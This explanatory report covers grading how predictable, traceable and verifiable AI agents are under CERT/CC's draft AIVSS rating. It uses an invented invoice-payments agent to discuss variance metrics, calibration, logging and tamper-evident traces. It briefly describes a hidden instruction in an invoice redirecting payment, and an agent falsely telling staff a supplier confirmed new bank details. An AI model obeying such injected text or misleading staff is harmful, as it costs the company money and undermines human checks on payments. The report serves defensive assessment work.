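# Predictability and influence of AI agents: grading how far their behaviour can be traced and verified

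## What the assessment asks about an agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that works on a task over several steps and acts through tools such as email, program code or a payment system. Predictability and Influence is a rating of how far people can anticipate an agent's behaviour and how far the agent could mislead them. An assessor grades the agent as Verifiable, Uncertain or Opaque. The rating comes from a draft by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that handles reports of security flaws in software. It is part of a larger model for deciding which flaws in AI agents an organisation should fix first.

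The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, finds no widely accepted definition of an agent in industry, standards bodies or research. Its working definition requires a system to be able to define its own goals as well as pursue them. The definition above is broader and includes systems that only pursue goals somebody gave them.

In this report, a run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from the instruction to the last action. A trace records, in order, the run's inputs, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, and any approvals that people gave.

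### A payments agent

An invented example illustrates these terms. A company uses an agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to a purchase order, pays amounts of up to 5,000 euros without approval, and writes to suppliers. A member of the finance staff must approve larger payments.

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 1,840 euros. The run begins when the agent picks up the email and ends when it has paid the invoice and replied. A good trace would include the email and its attachment, the search for a matching order, the order it returned, the text the model produced at each step, the payment instruction, the bank's confirmation and the reply to the supplier.

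### Why an assessor asks about more than damage

In CERT/CC's draft *AIVSS*, an assessor rates the damage an agent could do, including how much money the company could lose, separately at the top level of the model, under the name Systemic Impact, from Contained to Critical. A single unapproved payment can cost the company at most 5,000 euros whether an AI agent or a short script makes it, but few finance directors would feel the same about the two. Staff can work out in advance which invoices will cause trouble for the script and put an approval step there. They won't know where to put that step for an agent if nobody can anticipate its mistakes.

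Variation also weakens testing. OWASP notes that a flaw in an agent may appear only under certain chance conditions, so an assessor has to estimate how likely an attack is to work instead of just checking whether it does. Suppose a doctored invoice tricks the payments agent in one run out of fifty, and the runs are independent. A tester who sends the invoice ten times has about an 82 percent chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing no failures and passing the agent as safe. An attacker who sends it two hundred times has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

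### The definition and the three grades

The rating in CERT/CC's *AIVSS Predictability and Influence* covers both how far people can foresee what an AI system will do and the system's potential to "deceive or mislead users". CERT/CC's separate reference page, *Predictability and Influence*, has the same wording.

Verifiable is the best of the three grades. A Verifiable agent's behaviour is "traceable, reproducible, and backed by strong logging or proofs". Its outputs follow clear rules, any action can be checked independently, and surprises are rare and easy to diagnose. An Uncertain agent is mostly well structured but can deviate within known bounds, and some of its reasoning or interactions are hidden. An investigator may still find out what went wrong, but only with effort or by reconstructing the context. An Opaque agent's behaviour varies widely and is hard to trace or verify. CERT/CC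 warns that its actions "may appear coherent but cannot be reliably reproduced or audited", which is useful to know because coherent results tend to reassure people.

The difference is easiest to see after a mistake. Suppose the payments agent has paid the wrong supplier. If the agent is Verifiable, the staff run the same invoice again, get the same wrong payment and find the faulty rule. If it is Uncertain, they can see that it found two matching orders but not why it chose one, and they spend an afternoon reconstructing the choice from old emails. If it is Opaque, they run the invoice again, the payment comes out right, and they find nothing in the records to explain the difference.

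Each of these descriptions combines several properties that need not occur together. An agent with perfect logs and erratic behaviour fits none of the three well. CERT/CC therefore splits the judgement into four inputs, each with three levels, and a decision table assigns a grade to every combination of levels. Non-Determinism is how much the agent's outputs vary across repeats of the same execution. Opacity and Reflexivity is how far an observer can see and explain how the agent reasons and adapts. Verification Capability is whether anyone can verify the system's critical properties, by formal proof or practical means. Deceptiveness Potential is how convincingly the system's output could deceive someone, from plain structured data up to the imitation of a person.

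CERT/CC defines the last input as the potential of "AI-generated vulnerability reports" to deceive, but the input's levels mention deepfakes and social engineering, which have little to do with vulnerability reports. The narrow phrase is probably a slip in a draft, and the input only makes sense for something like a payments agent if it is read more broadly.

### Where the model comes from

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical. These scores leave out the situation of the organisation that has the flaw. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* gives the example of a developer who learns of a flaw in a library, a piece of ready-made code that her product depends on. She finds that her product never uses the flawed part. The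 flaw is still just as severe, but she has little reason to hurry, while the library's maker probably wants to fix it as soon as possible.

The Software Engineering Institute created Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. An analyst answers a short series of questions, each with a few permitted answers, then looks up the outcome in a decision table or tree instead of computing a score. For organisations that supply or run software, CERT/CC suggests four outcomes: Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle and Immediate. Other organisations build their own trees, such as CISA's, which ends in Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

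This lets a manager follow the path from the answers to the action, and dispute one answer without arguing about a formula. But it is coarse, because it doesn't rank flaws that have the same priority. CERT/CC leaves each organisation to decide which to address first.

The tables that CERT/CC labels "aivss" apply the same approach to agents. An assessor judges whether attackers already exploit a flaw, how great the systemic impact would be, and what Agentic Impact Level the agent has. The levels, in rising order of autonomy, are Copilot, Specialist and Prime Mover. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* derives the level from the agent's power to act, its environment and its Predictability and Influence grade.

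The grade can change what an organisation does even when the possible damage stays the same. Under CERT/CC's table, an agent with moderate power to act in a narrow, stable setting is a Copilot if its grade is Verifiable and a Specialist if its grade is Uncertain. Suppose somebody publishes a working attack on a flaw that could disrupt a major business function. If the agent is a Copilot, the flaw gets the priority Scheduled, and staff deal with it in their ordinary working time. If the agent is a Specialist, the priority is Out-of-Cycle, and staff deal with the flaw sooner, possibly with extra resources.

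CERT/CC intends the Agentic Impact Level to apply to the whole system, and recommends that organisations assess it periodically, for example at major updates, rather than for each reported flaw. They should reassess the grade that feeds into it on the same schedule. If the company with the payments agent replaced the agent's language model, it would have to grade the agent again.

All of this is a draft, although the tables carry the version number 1.0.0. Copies dated between December 2025 and March 2026 are on a staging site, where developers test web pages before publishing them. The introduction to the top-level model reads "AIVSS is... TODO WRITE ME", and the page on Predictability and Influence opens with "Some text". A contributor to the SSVC code on GitHub, ahouseholder (2025), described the staging site as a preview. It is unconfirmed whether CERT/CC has since moved the tables to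 its main SSVC site. An organisation that uses them now should note the date of its copy, since the definitions could still change.

The name also causes some confusion, because OWASP has its own AIVSS project, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, reports that the project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026. That version starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to ten characteristics of the agent, so the result is still a numerical score. In the same document, OWASP mentions a parallel effort with industry and academic partners to build SSVC decision trees for agentic risks. OWASP still calls that effort a draft and intends people to use it alongside the score.

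The passage does not name CERT/CC. The "aivss" tables likely belong to the OWASP effort, because they share its name and because non-determinism and "opacity and reflexivity" are both among OWASP's ten characteristics. OWASP's list does not include verification capability or deceptiveness, so an assessor who relies on the OWASP score alone never has to rate either.

A third source, the unsigned web tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, uses a similar name, AIVSS-SSVC, for its methodology. However, it sorts flaws by whether an assessor has found a risk factor present and then by CVSS severity, and has no Predictability and Influence grade.

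### Predictable, traceable, explainable, verifiable

In everyday talk about trustworthy software, people use these four words interchangeably. An assessor has to distinguish them because each requires different evidence and a system can have one of these properties without another.

An agent is predictable if someone can say in advance what it will do. A fixed program could replace the payments agent, paying every invoice whose order number and amount match an open order and keeping no logs. Anyone who had read the rule could predict what the program would do with a given invoice. But if a payment later turned out to be wrong, nobody could establish which file the program had read or what the order database had contained at that moment.

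An agent is traceable if somebody can reconstruct afterwards what it did and on what inputs. Suppose the payments agent keeps complete logs and receives an invoice that matches two half-delivered orders. It writes to the supplier, gets an ambiguous answer, and pays 60 percent of the amount. The next morning, the staff can follow every step, but none of them could have predicted what the agent did, and the logs will not help them much to predict how it will handle the next unusual invoice.

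An agent is explainable if somebody can give reasons for its behaviour that a person can follow. For example, a simple points system might hold an invoice when the supplier has a new bank account and an outside risk service rates the bank poorly. A clerk can explain every held invoice in one sentence, but she cannot predict which invoices the system will hold next week, because the ratings change daily and she does not control them.

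An agent is verifiable, in the ordinary sense, if somebody can independently check that a stated property of its behaviour holds. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the company's bank rejects any payment above 5,000 euros that lacks a second signature. By examining and testing this control, an auditor can confirm that no unapproved payment exceeds 5,000 euros, even if the agent's choices vary from run to run and nobody can explain its reasoning. This check does not verify other properties, such as whether the money goes to the right supplier.

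The name of the best grade, Verifiable, is therefore a little misleading. To earn it, an agent needs much more than one checkable property. Its behaviour must also be traceable and reproducible, with few surprises. The agent behind the bank's limit has one verifiable property but could still be graded Uncertain or even Opaque.

### Two senses of influence

The word "influence" can refer to two things. The first is anything outside the operator's instruction that changes what the agent does, such as a web page, a stored memory or another agent. For the payments agent, a hidden instruction in an invoice to pay a different account would be an external influence. The second is the agent's effect on people's beliefs. If the agent tells the finance staff that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details, and no supplier has, the staff now believe something false. The two can combine if the hidden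 instruction leads the agent to write the false message and a clerk then approves a large payment because of it.

In the title of the rating, "influence" has the second meaning, the power to deceive or mislead. The levels of Deceptiveness Potential describe the kind of output a system can produce, regardless of intent. External influences appear only in the definition of the Opaque grade, as something that may be hidden or unpredictable. None of the four inputs measures them directly. CERT/CC's closest measure is in the separate table for the agent's environment, where an assessor rates how far changes in the surroundings can redirect the agent. The same page also uses "influence" for the effect a system has on its operational environment, a meaning closer to plain power.

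The draft gives no reason for combining predictability and the power to mislead in one grade. A plausible reason is that people check agents largely by reading what the agents write, so a misleading message undermines the check. But an agent can be highly predictable and still mislead people. For example, a script might tell every supplier "your payment is on its way", whether or not that is true. The final grade alone doesn't show this distinction, so it would help to record the levels of the four inputs alongside it.

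## Measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies

Non-Determinism, the first of CERT/CC's four inputs, has three levels. An agent is Deterministic if its outputs are stable and involve no randomness, Bounded if its outputs vary within predictable limits, and High-Variance if its behaviour is unstable or ranges broadly. CERT/CC attaches no numbers to these levels, so two assessors could run the same tests and choose different levels. The draft also doesn't specify which outputs count. The payments agent might word its email to a supplier differently every time and still pay the same amount into the same account. An assessor should give more weight to the payment than to the wording, because a wrong payment is much harder to undo.

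### Why repeated runs differ

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input always gives the same text.

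A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it is set to always pick the most likely next word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces this to rounding and to the way servers group requests. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

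Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured how much a model's output varies by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company then swapped in calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same.

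The fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers have since built the method into SGLang, a program for running models on servers. A company that runs its own model could use it, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on what its provider offers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answers. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

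The same problem can affect agents, because the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace were acceptable, but a similar near-tie could determine whether the payments agent pays an invoice or queries it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same set of software problems. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variation between runs. For one agent, the reported variance was 0.7 percent at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 percent at temperature 0.

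Other variation comes from outside the model. If a supplier changes its website or an administrator renames a field in the order database, the agent gets a different input for what looks like the same task. A provider might also update a rented model without telling its customers, who would notice only that the agent had started to behave differently. Strictly, this is not non-determinism, because the conditions have changed, but it still makes the agent harder to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, since an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as its operating conditions become less like those of the original test.

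An assessor can separate the two kinds of variation by testing twice. In the first test, the agent works on frozen copies of the mailbox, the database and any web pages, so any variation comes from the agent itself. In the second, it works with live systems but no real money. The assessor should record the date and model version for each test.

### Comparing repeated runs

The basic measurement is to give the agent the same task n times and compare the runs. The assessor has to restore the mailbox and the database before each run, or the second run will start with an invoice that the agent has already paid.

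The first step is to measure outcomes, which requires deciding what counts as success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a set of 507 business tasks for agents, a run succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state, with no unwanted changes. *T1-Bench* (2026) also requires the agent to make the expected tool calls with the expected inputs. If the payments agent pays the right amount without searching for the order, it passes when only the final payment matters but fails when the search is an expected tool call.

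Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The score is designed to measure consistency separately from ability, so an agent that fails every run also scores 1.

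The next comparison is between sequences of actions. Suppose that in one run the payments agent reads an invoice, searches for the order, pays and replies. In another it reads the invoice, pays, searches for the order and replies. Counting each type of action would show no difference, because both runs contain the same four actions. Both may also end with the right payment, but in the second run the agent pays before checking for the order.

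Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure order separately. They count the fewest insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer sequence. Here two replacements are enough, so the distance is 2/4, or 0.5. Their score for a task is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of runs.

The assessor should read the worst runs individually, because an average can hide them. An agent that behaves well in 99 runs and empties an account in the hundredth still has a high average score. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude their safety measures from their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a decline in safety.

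### The chance that every run succeeds

An agent that succeeds at a task 95 percent of the time is still likely to fail at least once if it repeats the task many times. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k to measure this. Pass^k is the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not the payments agent, because a later correct payment doesn't undo earlier bad ones.

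If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 19 runs out of 20, and k is 8. A random group of 8 runs includes the one failure with probability 8/20, so the estimate is 12/20, or 0.60. A more obvious method, raising the success rate of 0.95 to the eighth power, gives 0.66.

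The second method treats 0.95 as the agent's true success rate, when it is only the rate in 20 runs. Errors in that rate don't cancel out after it has been raised to a power, because overestimates add more than underestimates take away. A small case makes this visible. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.5, so that the true pass^2 is 0.25, and the assessor runs the task only twice:

| Successes in two runs | Probability | Observed rate squared | C(c,2)/C(2,2) |
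|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The counting method is right on average, while squaring the observed rate gives too high a figure. But the counting method can still be imprecise. If the agent in the earlier example had failed twice in 20 runs instead of once, the estimate for k = 8 would have dropped from 0.60 to 0.35. If it had never failed, the estimate would have been 1.00, even though an agent that rarely fails could easily pass 20 runs in a row.

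Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the first of two tasks and always fails at the second, while another succeeds half the time at each. Both have a success rate of 50 percent, but for k = 8, the first has a pass^k of 0.5 and the second about 0.004. Staff could safely give the first agent the task it always succeeds at.

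An assessor needs more runs to detect smaller differences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 attempts at problems from a standard coding test, the score from a single pass through the test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, which could be due to chance. The range may differ for other tasks or models, so an assessor has to measure it for the agent being assessed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 passes through a test of 500 tasks, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed. A company with only a few test invoices would need more runs of each.

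### Predictability depends on the forecaster

An agent can vary little and still be hard to predict. Suppose a German supplier writes 1,840 euros as "1.840,00", and the payments agent reads the full stop as a decimal point and pays 1.84 euros. It does this in all 20 runs, so it gets a perfect score on a consistency test, even though nobody in the finance department expected the error. Another agent might file 5 percent of invoices under the wrong cost centre, more or less at random. Staff can't tell which invoices it will misfile, but they can expect about 50 in every 1,000 and set aside time to correct them.

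Whether a failure is predictable also depends on who is predicting it. The German invoice would not have surprised a developer who had read the code that converts amounts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) accounts for this by defining a system's unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecasting method in a given set can achieve within a budget, such as a limit on data or computing power. A better method or a bigger budget can therefore make an unchanged system more predictable.

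One example uses six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5 percent, but differ in how easily their results can be predicted. One car does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a forecaster can predict each car's result well by knowing whether that one condition is present. For two other cars, the forecaster needs to know about both the bends and the fog. For the last two, neither fact helps much, and a passenger has little information to use except the average.

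Under this definition, a deterministic system is perfectly predictable to a forecaster with unlimited computing power, who could work out what it will do. This is little help to someone with limited time, such as a clerk who has ten minutes to get through a pile of invoices. An agent that always fails is also perfectly predictable, so Zhou and colleagues look for a balance between predictability and good results.

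The assessment would be useful to the company if it described the cases in which the agent works reliably. If the agent does well on invoices with one matching order but is unpredictable on the rest, staff can let it pay the first kind and handle the others themselves. The assessor should record whose forecasts the assessment relies on, because the vendor may be able to predict the agent's behaviour from thousands of old traces when the people who approve payments cannot.

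### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts need testing too. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, about 80 percent of the invoices with a forecast of 0.8 should turn out right. The forecaster can be a person, a separate program or the agent itself, when asked how confident it is.

Suppose the payments agent handles ten invoices and gets eight right. Forecaster A gave every invoice a 0.8 probability of being right. Forecaster B gave 0.95 to the eight that turned out right and 0.2 to the two that turned out wrong. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but only Forecaster B's forecasts help a clerk decide which invoices to check. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to tell the invoices the agent will get right from those it will get wrong.

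The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. For each invoice, take the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better:

- Forecaster A: (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16
- Forecaster B: (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.01

An overconfident forecaster who gave every invoice 0.99 would score about 0.20, worse than both.

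Even an ideal forecaster can't always reach a Brier score of zero. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads on every toss, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Some of an agent's variation may be random in the same way. If so, studying the agent more will improve estimates of how often it makes errors but won't help predict when the next one will occur.

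### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest of these measurements. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and *τ-bench*. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. They used 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to 0 where the provider allowed it. The group also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

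They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the figures, on scales from 0 to 1 except for accuracy:

| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in the types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
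| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

An agent would score about 0.87 for outcomes if 80% of its tasks had the same outcome in all five runs and the rest had the same outcome in four of the five. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it failed so regularly. All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they used than in the order they used them.

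The gap between accuracy and reliability is easy to overstate. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable overall, and the two scales measure different things, so a slower rise on one doesn't prove much by itself. Individual measures are more informative. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but consistency has improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

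In the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Most models' stated confidence predicted which tasks they had got right no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. If the payments agent behaved like most of these models, the company couldn't rely on it to flag its own doubtful payments.

The final version of the study adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The tracker lists no later models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones have done better. The consistency figures in the first version of the study are flawed because an error in the formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed, and some agents could reach the GAIA answers during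 the test. The researchers have corrected both problems.

The study also used only two sets of tasks, which cover little of what agents do at work, and only one software setup for each. The tests ran at temperature 0, so the results may overstate how consistent agents are at the higher settings people often use. The figures are a reason to test the payments agent itself, since neither benchmark represents a company's own invoices.

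### A level for the payments agent

Because CERT/CC sets no boundaries, the company should write its own before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to draw them around whatever the agent did. Suppose it settles on these rules:

- Deterministic: every run of a task has the same actions and the same payment.
- Bounded: every result is on a list that the staff wrote in advance, including known errors, and no error occurs in more than one run in ten of any task.
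- High-Variance: anything else.

The assessor picks ten old invoices and gives each to the agent 20 times, using frozen copies of the company's systems. The invented results are:

| Invoice | Number of invoices | Correct runs | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matching order | 7 | 140 of 140 | 1.00 |
| Partly delivered order | 2 | 40 of 40 | 1.00 |
| Duplicate of a paid invoice | 1 | 19 of 20 | 0.60 |

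For the partly delivered orders, the agent sometimes paid for the goods that had arrived and sometimes wrote to the supplier first. The company accepts both. In one run with the duplicate invoice, the agent paid 1,840 euros a second time. An assessor who reported only the average pass^8 over the ten invoices, which is 0.96, would hide this problem.

The agent's level is Bounded. Its actions differ between runs, so it is not Deterministic, but double payment was on the staff's list of known errors and happened in only one run out of 20. The result is narrow because it rests on a single duplicate invoice. If the assessor tested five more duplicates and the agent paid one of them twice in three runs out of 20, the level would change to High-Variance. A single payment to a supplier unrelated to the invoice would also change it to High-Variance, because that error was not on the list.

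The company could reach Deterministic by using fixed rules to match and pay invoices and leaving the model only to write the emails, provided that the wording doesn't count as an action. Running its own model with deterministic software would also make identical inputs give identical results. But real invoices are rarely identical, and a new date or a differently worded email could still change what the agent does.

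## Recording what an agent did

In one of the assessor's test runs, the payments agent paid a duplicate invoice for 1,840 euros a second time. The assessor noticed at once because they already knew the right result. In ordinary use, the company might not find out until the supplier's next statement arrives. By then the order database has changed and nobody remembers the day, so the staff depend on what the software recorded during the run. CERT/CC requires strong logging for the grade Verifiable, so an assessor needs a list of what the logs should contain.

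### What a trace has to contain

A good trace lets an outsider work out what happened in a run, and on whose authority, without asking anyone involved. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose an inventory of what an agent may do, which should also show whether investigators could reconstruct an incident. They look for logs of instructions, tool calls, retrieved documents and approvals, a set period for keeping them, and protection against tampering. But a company fills in this inventory before it deploys the agent, so investigators still need the logs to find out what the agent did.

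Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected complete traces of failed runs. For each step they recorded which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and its raw exchanges with tools. For the whole run they kept the agents' configuration and code. Their format has no field for approvals, which matter little in a research test but a great deal in a finance department. The payments agent needs items from both lists, plus the time of each step:

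| Missing from the trace | Question that nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Did the same model handle this invoice and the ones that went well last month? |
| Instructions in force | Was the limit for unapproved payments already 5,000 euros that day? |
| Retrieved content | Did the database show the order as open, or did the agent misread it? |
| Tool calls with inputs and results | Did the agent pay twice by choice, or retry after an error message from the bank? |
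| Identity and authority | Did the agent or a clerk make the payment, and with whose access rights? |
| Approvals | Who agreed to the payment, and what did that person see? |
| Handovers between agents | Which agent introduced the wrong account number? |
| Time | Did the approval come before the payment or after it? |

The trace should hold the retrieved content, not just a link to it. If the agent read the order database on Monday and a clerk corrected the entry on Tuesday, the link will show the corrected entry, and the agent's decision will seem to make no sense.

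It can be hard to establish who allowed an agent's action, even when the trace records an approval. Suppose the agent pays 7,200 euros into a supplier's new bank account, and the trace contains the word "approved". An auditor still needs to know which rule required the approval, who gave it and what that person saw on screen. If the screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, that person never approved the new account. The auditor also needs to know whose login the agent used, because if it works under a clerk's name, the bank's records will list her as the author of payments she has never seen.

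Agent logs are often weak on exactly this point. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published up to August 2026. They found that logging methods usually keep inputs, outputs and running context, while fewer keep permissions or the agent's reasoning. Software can observe inputs and outputs directly, but a developer has to attach a permission to an action on purpose. Later analysis can't recover what nobody recorded. It can only infer it. (Recorded reasoning raises the further problem of whether it is faithful.)

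Wang and colleagues also found that methods record handovers between agents less consistently than each agent's own work. Suppose the company splits its agent in two, with one agent reading invoices and the other paying them. Even if each keeps a perfect log of its own work, nobody can match the 300 messages the first agent sent on a busy day with the 300 the second received unless the logs share an identifier for each invoice.

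### Logging, replay and reproduction

Logging only produces the record. An investigator can then replay the run with software that steps through the trace and supplies the recorded model outputs and tool results. The software doesn't call the model or the bank, so no money moves. A replay could show, for instance, that the company's own code turned "1.840,00" into 1.84 after the model had copied the amount correctly. Because the model doesn't run during a replay, the investigator can't use it to find out what the model would have done with a different invoice.

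To reproduce the run, the investigator gives the agent the same inputs and runs it again. This often fails because the agent can behave differently on the same inputs. An error that occurs in one run out of 20 will probably not recur on the first new attempt, but the company can still use a good trace to prove that it happened.

An investigator can also combine replay with live running by replaying the run up to a suspicious step, changing that step and letting the agent continue from there. Wang and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence than reading the log, since a reader can find a step that looks wrong without learning whether it affected the outcome. They also note that few studies do it. The method requires a test copy of every system the agent touches, and some actions can't be undone.

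A single better result could be due to chance, so the investigator has to rerun the agent many times from the same point, with and without the change, and compare how often the error occurs.

### Protecting the record from changes

A trace is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. One safeguard is append-only storage, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. This prevents ordinary users and the agent itself from altering the trace, but an administrator who controls the storage may be able to turn the restriction off.

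Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can find a second text that has the same hash. The chain for the payments agent works like this:

1. The logging software writes entry 1, "received invoice for 1,840 euros", and computes its hash, H1.
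2. It writes entry 2, "paid 1,840 euros", adds H1 to the text, and computes the hash of both together, H2.
3. It adds H2 to entry 3, computes H3, and continues in the same way.
4. Every evening, the company sends the latest hash to an outside auditor.
5. To check the log, the auditor recomputes the whole chain from entry 1 and compares the result with the hashes she has received.

Suppose somebody later changes the amount in entry 2 to 840 euros. H2 changes, so H3 changes, and so does every hash after it. A careful forger would recompute them all and leave a chain with no visible break. But the forger can't change the hash the auditor already has, which no longer matches the recomputed one. Without the auditor's copy, the chain offers little protection against somebody who controls the whole file.

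A forger who acts in the afternoon can also rebuild the chain before the auditor receives that evening's message. Sending messages more often leaves less time to do this.

Hash chaining can't prove that the record is complete or true. If the software crashes after the agent has paid but before recording the payment, the next entry joins the chain normally, with no sign of the missing one. If somebody else uses A. Weber's login and the software records "approved by A. Weber", the chain preserves the false entry.

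A company can look for missing entries by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't produce. The assessor of the payments agent should pick payments from the bank statement and search for their traces. Starting from the log wouldn't reveal missing entries, because every payment found there has one. Suppose the assessor picks 40 payments and finds a trace for each. The record of payments looks complete, but two of the three payments above 5,000 euros were approved through a login that four clerks share, so the company can't establish who approved them.

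The same idea can guide where a company records events. Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared work inside the agent's software, where they have access to its instructions and context. Others intercept traffic at the boundary, for example at a gateway between the agent and the bank, and only a few do both. A gateway can record actions that the agent's software leaves out, but often without the context needed to explain them.

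Permanent storage also conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. The company can keep invoices and emails in separate storage and put only their hashes in the chain. If the law then requires it to delete an email, it can do so without breaking the chain, although nobody will be able to read that part of the run again.

### How well investigators find the faulty step

Someone still has to read the trace to find what caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this, using 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, almost half an hour per run, and each expert was unsure about 15 to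 30 percent of the answers.

The best method for identifying the responsible agent was correct in 53.5 percent of cases. A different method was best at finding the step, and it was correct in 14.2 percent. Models that read the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing would have. In the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

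Those results mostly come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, used the same collection to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They also tried converting each log into a graph that shows which later steps reused the results of earlier ones. The model then worked backwards through the graph and checked each link against the original log. None of the models in this comparison had the correct answer to the task:

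| Runs | Method | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically assembled systems | GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% |
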